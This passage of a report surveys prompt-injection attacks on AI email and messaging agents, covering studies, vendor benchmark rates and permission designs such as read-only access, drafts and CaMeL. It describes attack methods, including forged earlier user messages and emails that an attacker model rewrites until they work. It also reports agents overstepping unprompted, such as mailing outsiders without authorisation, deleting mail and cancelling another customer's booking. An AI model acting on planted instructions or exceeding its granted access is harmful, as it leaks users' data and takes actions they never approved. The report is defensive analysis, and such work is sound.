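| ClawSafety, on OpenClaw | Web page | 20–60% |

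Group chat did so badly in LivePI because the harness, OpenClaw, gave messages from other group members the same label as messages from the user. The model therefore had little chance of telling a stranger in the group from its user. A change to the harness could fix this, but OpenClaw already labelled email correctly, as tool output, and some email attacks still worked.

Email attacks on Kimi K2.5 succeeded 6% of the time in LivePI and 60% of the time in ClawSafety, on the same harness, so differences between models don't explain the gap between the two tests' email rates. The ClawSafety emails seemed to come from coworkers who appeared elsewhere in the agent's files, and their requests fitted the work in progress. Wei and colleagues had also revised the emails repeatedly to make them more convincing. They counted an attack as successful even if the secret appeared only in a draft, so in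 some of these cases a user would still have had the chance to stop the leak.

The researchers directly tested the effect of familiar names in eight cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 40 planted secrets. It leaked all 40 when the files named the colleagues, and 19 when job titles replaced the names. Long conversations also made attacks more effective. In a sample of eight finance cases, the success rate against Sonnet rose from 50% in 10-turn conversations to 77.5% in 64-turn ones.

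Sonnet was still the safest of the five models in ClawSafety. It never forwarded login details or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the cases that called for it. In LivePI, email attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 (one of 50) and most often against GPT-5.3-Codex (ten of 50). Zhao and colleagues report one result per case, so a second run might produce somewhat different figures.

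Running the whole agent in a sandbox did not make email attacks less successful, and a sandbox has no obvious way to make a model less likely to believe an email. Sonnet fell for 45% of the attacks on ordinary OpenClaw and 58.3% on NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version. The difference may be due to chance, because the NemoClaw percentages seem to come from only 24 of the 40 email cases. The test also couldn't measure how much NemoClaw's network limits would have helped, because the researchers intercepted outgoing actions anyway.

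Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence for GPT-5.3-Codex that filtered suspicious text before the model read it, then checked each tool call against fixed rules that could block it or send it to a person for review. None of the attacks achieved its goal, and in a separate set of harmless tasks the defence interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls. However, the researchers had written seven of the rules to protect specific targets of their own attacks, such as the wallet, and they caution that the result does not show general protection.

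### Emails rewritten until they work

LivePI used attacks fixed in advance, but in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), the attacker could learn from failed attempts. The target was an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user asked it only to read or summarise mail, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway.

A second copy of the model acted as the attacker and wrote the hostile email. If the assistant didn't send anything, a judge model analysed why, and the attacker rewrote the email. The attacker could make up to 15 attempts in each of three series. The original emails had worked in 0.67% of cases. With rewriting, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios.

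Most of the successful emails contained no obvious command to the assistant. They usually included a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to have agreed to a reply. The assistant had attributed a plain claim of permission to the sender, but it treated the forged message as the user's own words. Without further rewriting, about nine in ten of the finished emails also succeeded against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 63.3% succeeded against GPT-5.4.

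The attack was easier because the attacker knew the assistant's instructions, which told the assistant not to ask the user before sending. The harm was also milder than in LivePI, because many of the emails were meant only to get a routine confirmation. The 96.7% therefore doesn't measure an attacker's chance of stealing someone's tax returns.

Filters did poorly against this kind of email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The detectors read only the email, but whether the claim is true depends on what the user has said elsewhere.

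Agents also overstepped when nobody was attacking them. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email combined a request that the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, with one that the user had not, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside email needed their approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. However, the tasks were short and did not test whether agents would still follow the rule after compaction.

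### Whether the problem is permanent

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training may never solve this, because an attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. Suppose the receipts agent gets an email saying that the accountant has a new address and that the user has agreed to send the receipts there. The agent should use the new address if the email is true, but doing so would send the receipts to a thief if it is false.

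The mathematical version assumes that the agent has exactly the same information in both cases. Let *p* be the probability that it acts on that information. Because the agent can't tell the cases apart, *p* is the same in both:

- chance of obeying the attacker when the claim is false: p
- chance of refusing a genuine request when the claim is true: 1 − p

The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that never acts on the false email also never acts on the true one.

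The proof is correct, but it covers only cases that the agent can't distinguish, and it doesn't show how common these are. According to the paper, extra checks can remove the ambiguity. For instance, the receipts agent could ask the user, or the accountant could sign the message with a cryptographic key. The experiment's most common attack, a forged message from the user, also seems detectable, because the message would normally be missing from the user's Sent folder. The 96.7% figure is better evidence that current agents fail to check where a claim came from than that checking is impossible.

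The two errors may also have very different costs. If a fraction *f* of such claims are false, obeying a false one costs *D*, and refusing a true one costs *B*, then:

expected cost = f × p × D + (1 − f) × (1 − p) × B

Suppose that one claim in 100 is false, that acting on it would cost $5,000, and that refusing a genuine request causes a delay that costs $5. Always acting costs an average of $50 per message, while always refusing costs $4.95. Under the theorem the agent cannot avoid errors entirely, but its user can have it make the less expensive kind, which here is refusing genuine requests.

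The argument is stronger against agents that have to work alone. Each check covers only certain claims, and attackers can invent others. People also delegate their email largely to avoid answering questions about it, and an agent that asks too often causes approval fatigue. So the problem is probably permanent for an agent that must act on claims nobody verifies, but not for every agent that reads email.

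Developers are pessimistic about detection for more practical reasons. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* says that no detector catches every injection, so Google also uses fixed rules outside the model to limit which links Gemini can open. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

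### Rates that developers report

Resistance to attacks has nevertheless improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic reported much lower attack success rates for Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. TechFeed reports that Anthropic then moved to a newer benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, because its models had almost stopped failing the old one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results on the newer benchmark.

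| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were tested on different benchmarks, so the higher figure for Opus 4.8 does not mean that it was the weaker model. On the newer benchmark, the best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%.

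OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks that hid instructions in outside content, so about one in 35 succeeded, and 99.99% of direct attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, which come from a different test. Companies also differ in how much they publish. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 that didn't show the effect of repeated attempts, and Google gave no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

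Attacks' success rate also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and after 200 attempts the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. By July 2026, Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, though neither model's results are specific to email.

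Some outside results are less encouraging. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded in long business tasks against the leading models of every provider it tested. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes academic research on small models that the researchers had trained to resist injection. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their attacks about 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of 40 scenarios, which the researchers had picked because they were known weak spots.

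### Small rates in an open mailbox

Strangers can write to a mailbox as often as they like, so even a 0.1% success rate per attempt is a risk. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

Real attack attempts aren't independent. If they were, the success rate against Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts would be 9.5%, but the measured rate was 5–6%, even though the attackers were adapting. For Opus 4.5, the rate would be 99%, but the measured rate was 63%. Almost every attack seems to fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others, so extrapolating from the success rate of one attempt can overstate the risk to a particular mailbox.

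An attacker who doesn't care which mailbox they get into is more likely to succeed. At a success rate of 0.1%, sending one message to each of 100,000 agents would work about 100 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The attacker could also send the message that worked best in earlier tests, even if those tests used a different model, as the rewritten emails showed.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an OpenClaw agent with a Gmail account reveal the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the agent never revealed the secret. If these had been independent attempts of similar quality, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%.

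The agent used Opus 4.6, the model that fell for one email in 50 in LivePI, but its job was easier. Its instructions named the secret file and told the agent never to reveal it. They also told the agent not to reply to anyone, so attackers learned little from their failures. After about 500 emails, the agent wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. Obvious attacks also led it to treat later emails in the same batch with more suspicion, until Irarrázaval had it read each email separately. An agent that sorts ordinary mail gets fewer warnings and usually has to act on some of what it reads.

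### What simulated inboxes leave out

Hostile emails in a simulation go straight to the agent, whereas real ones must first get past a spam filter. Mail providers may also react to unusual activity, as Google did when it suspended the account of Irarrázaval's agent for three days after the flood of messages. Simulations without these defences probably overstate how often a crude attack would succeed.

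These experiments may understate the danger from a careful attacker. A real mailbox contains years of correspondence, and an attacker who has broken into a friend's account can imitate the friend's style and continue an old conversation. The ClawSafety result on familiar names suggests that this would help the attacker. Zhao and colleagues used working accounts partly because simulations can miss details such as contacts, attachments and whether a message is delivered, but these were test accounts without a real person's history.

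The inbox experiment also had no real user, because a script told the agent to keep going however many emails it had deleted. A person might have noticed the first deletion and stopped the agent, or might have been asleep until it finished. Deleted mail went to the trash, where its owner could have recovered it.

None of these experiments measures how many hostile messages an ordinary mailbox receives. An agent that gets one well-made attack a year is at much lower risk than one that gets ten a day, even if both run on the same model.

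## Ways of limiting email and messaging access, and what they cost

People cannot control how many hostile messages reach their mailbox, but they can limit what an agent may do with them. Suppose the user from the receipts job needs to move Thursday's meeting with their accountant to the following week. This means finding the email thread, checking the calendar, writing to the accountant, reading the answer and changing the calendar entry. The table shows seven ways to divide this work between the user and the agent, roughly from strictest to loosest.

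| Agent's access | What the agent does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Suggests wording for a message the user pastes in | Everything else |
| Its own account | Writes to the accountant from its own address | Forwards the thread, changes the calendar |
| Read-only | Finds the thread and suggests free times | Writes and sends the email |
| Drafts | Also writes the email | Checks and sends it |
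| Approved recipients | Agrees a time with the accountant | Writes to anyone who isn't on the list |
| Confirmation | Sends each email once the user approves | Reads and approves each email |
| Full access | Everything | Corrects any mistakes afterwards |

### No access, or a separate account

An agent with no email access can't delete mail, send it or read the archive. A hostile email affects it only if the user pastes the text in. But the agent can't look anything up, so it may suggest a meeting time when the user is busy. This wastes a few minutes for one meeting, and far more for someone who arranges ten a day.

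An agent with its own email address can correspond with people without access to the user's mailbox. For example, the user can forward a thread with an accountant, and the agent can write to the accountant as the user's assistant. The agent can't leak years of private mail or open the user's password-reset links, but it can still get a date wrong or be misled by a hostile reply.

The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested had their own accounts. They answered routine mail and referred suspicious messages to their owners on Discord. One agent, Ash, still gave a stranger other people's emails, so a separate account protects only the information that people keep out of it. The agents also needed a lot of human help to open their accounts.

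Companies can create a service account, which is a Google account for a program instead of a person. Anthropic lets administrators connect one to Claude and choose its permissions, such as reading Drive files only. To reach Gmail, the administrator must also name a user for the service account to impersonate. If that user is an employee, the agent gets access to the employee's mail, so the service account does little to keep the two separate.

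### Read-only access

With read-only access, the agent can find the accountant's thread and suggest Tuesday at ten, but the user has to write the email. The agent can't delete messages, as Summer Yue's agent did, or contact strangers through the mailbox.

An agent with read-only access to email can still read a hostile message and give the user a false summary. It can also leak mail through another tool, such as a web browser. With a browser, it could request a password reset on a shopping site and open the reset link that arrives by email, so read-only access doesn't protect the user's other accounts unless something also limits the browser.

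Restricting the agent to selected mail is harder. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* says ChatGPT can start a task when an email arrives from a chosen sender or with a chosen subject. But the task can use all the access the user authorised for the connected account, so the condition seems to control when the task runs, not what it can read. A user who wants a firmer limit could have Gmail forward only the accountant's messages to the agent's own account.

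Slack has separate search permissions for public channels, private channels, group messages and direct messages. An agent with only the public channel permission can't search private conversations, but it may still read hostile text that a colleague has pasted into a public channel.

An agent may retain information it has already read after the user withdraws its access. If the user has turned on ChatGPT's memory, ChatGPT may keep information from connected Google apps to personalise later answers. OpenAI says that disconnecting an app doesn't delete saved memories.

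### Drafts that a person sends

If the agent can write drafts but not send them, the user can catch a wrong date or recipient before anyone else sees it. The user loses little time by sending messages manually if writing them takes longer. When Claude gained the ability to send Gmail messages, one user objected that "sending the email was never the hard part", as quoted in TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*.

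The delay is longer when a conversation takes several rounds. If the accountant replies that Tuesday is impossible, the next draft stays unsent until the user comes back.

In Gmail, the harness has to enforce the limit that lets an agent draft email but not send it, because Google's permission for creating drafts, `gmail.compose`, also allows sending. The harness has to leave out the send tool and keep the access token, the credential that Google accepts, away from the agent's shell. If it does both, the model can't send through Gmail even if an attacker persuades it to try.

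An agent that can't send email may still be able to leak private information through the calendar. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude's calendar connector can create events and change their attendee lists. Google Calendar can then email invitations to the attendees. A hidden instruction could make the agent invite an attacker to an event whose description contains private information. A user who blocks sending should therefore also require approval for calendar changes and for sharing files in Google Drive.

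### Approved recipients only

Suppose the agent can send email without asking for approval, but only to the user's accountant. It can arrange a new meeting time over three or four messages while the user does something else. If software outside the model checks the recipient's address, a hidden instruction to email the user's tax return to a stranger will fail.

A list of approved recipients doesn't limit what the agent can send them. The agent can still send the accountant the wrong thing, such as a medical letter, and an attacker who takes over the accountant's mailbox can read whatever the agent sends there. The Cowork file theft showed the same weakness in a list of approved websites.

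Keeping the list up to date takes some work. If the accountant changes address, the user has to approve the new one. But this also means that a false change-of-address email can't redirect the agent on its own.

Most people can't easily restrict which recipients an agent can email. The Gmail controls that Anthropic and OpenAI document work by type of action, such as reading or sending, not by recipient. A company that runs the agent's mail account could enforce a recipient list on its own mail server.

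### Confirmation of each message

With confirmation, the agent prepares an email and the harness sends it once the user approves it. The user can catch the same mistakes as with drafts, and the agent can continue as soon as the user approves.

How much an approval request helps depends on what the user reads. In June 2026, a journalist asked ChatGPT to send an email, and ChatGPT asked him to approve it first, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. He had to click "Details" to see the exact message, so a hurried user could click "Allow" without seeing it.

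A check is worth making if it costs less than the harm it prevents:

cost of the user's time < q × r × D

Here *q* is the chance that an email contains a serious error, *r* is the chance that the user notices it, and *D* is the cost of the error. Suppose one email in 500 has an error that would cost $200, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. Reading an email for 20 seconds costs about 17 cents. If the user catches half the errors, the check prevents an average of 20 cents of harm per email, so it is barely worthwhile.

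Suppose the user catches only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The check then prevents about 5 cents of harm and isn't worth 20 seconds of the user's time. A three-second glance would cost 2.5 cents and still be worthwhile, though it would let most errors through. These prices are invented, and the testers were reviewing commands, not emails. There seems to be no public measurement of how often people catch a bad email that an agent is about to send.

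The calculation also suggests asking the user for approval more selectively. An email with a tax return attached can do far more harm than one that tells the accountant "Tuesday at ten is fine." A harness that asks only about attachments and new recipients would give the user fewer prompts to read, but it would let an email with a wrong date go out unchecked.

### Full access

With full access, the agent reschedules the meeting without involving the user. It can also act on a hostile email, delete the thread or write to the wrong person, and the user finds out only afterwards. Of the seven options, only this one lets an agent handle any correspondence overnight.

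Permission to change bookings carries similar risks. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, said the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. An agent that has to fit in an accountant's meeting could cancel someone else's.

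### What Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants allow

The products have moved quickly towards the looser options. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude's Gmail connector as read-only, and Claude couldn't create drafts. Anthropic added sending in August, according to 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*.

Claude can now send, reply to and forward Gmail messages. It asks for approval by default, except in auto mode, where it can send emails without asking unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on several plans. Users who want to approve each email can switch to manual mode or, where the option exists, set the tool to "Always ask".

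ChatGPT has up to four permission levels for connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

| Setting | When ChatGPT asks |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Before reading or changing anything |
| Allow read actions | Before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Possibly before higher-risk actions, which it may instead refuse |
| Allow all actions | No additional prompts for supported actions |

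OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need more review. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", but a user may be able to choose that option for a single app.

Google's Gemini appeared stricter in June 2026, when it told TechRadar's journalist that it couldn't send an email but could help write one. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, though, and Google may have changed the product since.

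Anthropic's *Slack* lists tools in Claude's Slack connector for searching, reading, and sending messages. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* describes a connector that can search Slack and, if an administrator enables the actions, join channels and upload files, which can disclose as much as messages.

Companies can also add these assistants to Slack, where anyone in a channel can address them. ChatGPT ignores Slack guests and doesn't work in Slack Connect channels, which a company shares with other organisations, according to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*. This stops many outsiders from giving it instructions directly. Claude asks before using someone's own connectors in a channel, and that person can review the results before Claude posts them, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors*.

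ChatGPT can send messages in Microsoft Teams if the organisation has approved the permission. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may ask" for confirmation first. According to OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT*, administrators can't select individual permissions on the Microsoft screen where they grant them. They have to accept the whole request or cancel it, so any narrowing of the permissions has to happen beforehand.

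### Who enforces each limit

The service itself can enforce some limits. Slack requires the `chat:write` permission to send a message, so an app without it can't post, whatever the model outputs. Even if a connector's developer adds new tools later, those tools can't do more than the account permits.

The harness enforces approval prompts, which makes them easier to remove. Slack publishes a sample app that has permission to post as the user. The sample code for connecting it to an OpenAI model sets the approval requirement to "never". A programmer who copies this code gets an agent that can post in the user's name without asking.

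Other limits are only instructions to the model. An example in OpenAI's *GPT Action Library* connects a custom version of ChatGPT to Gmail and lets it read, write and send emails. The instructions tell the model to respect the user's privacy and handle data securely, but they don't prevent it from sending a careless email. Pirch and colleagues point out that later text in the model's context can override any security advice given this way.

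OpenClaw's developers also call such instructions "soft guidance only" in their security guide, and tell users to rely on tool restrictions, approvals, sandboxing and lists of permitted senders. By default, the agent ignores direct messages from strangers until its owner approves them. This limits who can address the agent, but hostile text can still reach it through an email or a web page, and by default it also receives quoted text from people who aren't on the list.

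The guide also advises companies not to sign a shared agent in to anyone's personal Google or Apple account. The default settings are less cautious, however, and let OpenClaw run shell commands on its host without approval.

According to OpenAI, choosing a stricter setting in ChatGPT doesn't revoke the permission that Google has already granted. To end that access, the user has to disconnect the account.

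### Separating reading from acting

Every option that lets an agent read mail still leaves a weakness, because the model that reads a stranger's text also chooses the agent's next action. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

OpenClaw recommends having a second agent, with no tools, read untrusted text and pass a summary to the main agent. The second agent can't send anything even if a hostile email deceives it. But its summary might repeat the hostile instruction, and the main agent might obey it. Anthropic warns that this is more likely if the main agent trusts the summary more than it would the original email. Neither OpenClaw's guide nor Anthropic's post gives a success rate for this arrangement.

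Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further by fixing the plan before any model reads the mail. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. For the accountant's meeting, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no emails. It writes a short program that looks up the meeting, finds free times, emails the accountant, reads the reply and updates the calendar.
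2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
3. When the program needs the new time from the accountant's reply, a second model with no tools reads the reply and extracts it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter applies fixed rules. One rule might allow a calendar entry to go only to people who were already invited.

A hostile reply that asks for the user's tax return can't add a step to the program, but it can still supply a false time, because the program has to take the time from the reply.

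On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee applies only to what the rules cover, so somebody has to write good rules for each tool.

CaMeL works for arranging the meeting if the accountant simply picks a time. But if the accountant answers, "Ask my colleague Priya, who keeps my diary", the plan has no step for writing to Priya, so the user would have to make a new request. Replies like this are common in ordinary correspondence, and the benchmark may not represent them well.

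Agents that work through the screen lose more performance under this design, because they normally decide each click from what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) adapted the design by having the planner write out possible branches in advance. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use. An attacker could still try to steer the agent into the wrong branch with a misleading screen.

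These are the clearest measurements of how much work a restriction prevents, but they cover an experimental design that few people use. For everyday options, such as read-only or draft-only access, no public experiment seems to have given the same agent the same mail under each limit and measured how much work was lost.

### Official guidance and bans

On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. They included the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency.

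The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an attacker putting a malicious prompt in a phishing email, causing an agent that monitors the mailbox to download malware. Cybersecurity agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data, and ideally to use them only for low-risk tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

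Most work mailboxes contain sensitive data, so giving an agent full access to one is hard to reconcile with that advice. Giving the agent its own account, or having it draft replies to selected mail, fits the advice better.

The US standards body NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that gives priority to agents' identity, authorisation and security, according to Shapira and colleagues. Technical standards in these areas could eventually help a mail service recognise an agent and give it fewer rights than its owner.

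Some organisations have gone further and kept OpenClaw out. Wired reported in February 2026 that Meta and other technology companies had restricted its use over security fears. In March, Bloomberg reported that China had moved to keep it off office computers at state-run companies and government agencies. These decisions show that large organisations considered the risk serious, but not how often the agent caused harm. A ban on one program also need not apply to a connector with narrower permissions.

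### The case for giving agents access

Much office work consists of messages, so an agent that can't communicate leaves much of the job to a person. Moving one meeting with an accountant may take five emails, and if the agent can only write drafts, each one waits for the user to send it. The delay also affects the accountant, who can't offer the old slot to another client until the user replies.

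Allowing drafts and messages to approved recipients restores much of this benefit. An agent could schedule routine meetings with listed colleagues on its own and draft messages to everyone else for the user to send. People who write mostly to strangers, such as customer service staff, would gain much less.

Defenders of access also argue that bans backfire. An employee who can't use an approved agent may connect a work mailbox to an unapproved one at home, where the company can't set permissions or see what happened. This is plausible, but it is a stronger reason to avoid a total ban than to grant full access. Administrators can approve a connector and still disable sending. Slack lets workspace administrators approve and manage every agent connection of this kind, and OpenAI lets them turn off individual Google actions. It is unclear how many people turn to unapproved agents after a ban,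 or whether a limited connector would satisfy them.

Repeated confirmations are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because users tend to approve prompts less carefully as they see more of them. This is a good reason not to rely on confirmation alone, but it doesn't justify letting agents send messages unattended. The harness can reduce the number of prompts in other ways, such as removing tools the task doesn't need. For example, an agent that only has to move a meeting doesn't need permission to forward or delete mail.

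Both the agencies and OpenClaw's developers recommend starting with little access and adding more gradually. This advice applies to an agent's permissions as well as to the amount of mail it handles. Yue tried her agent on a small inbox first, but she could also have limited it to reading and drafting when it started on her real inbox, and allowed deletion later.
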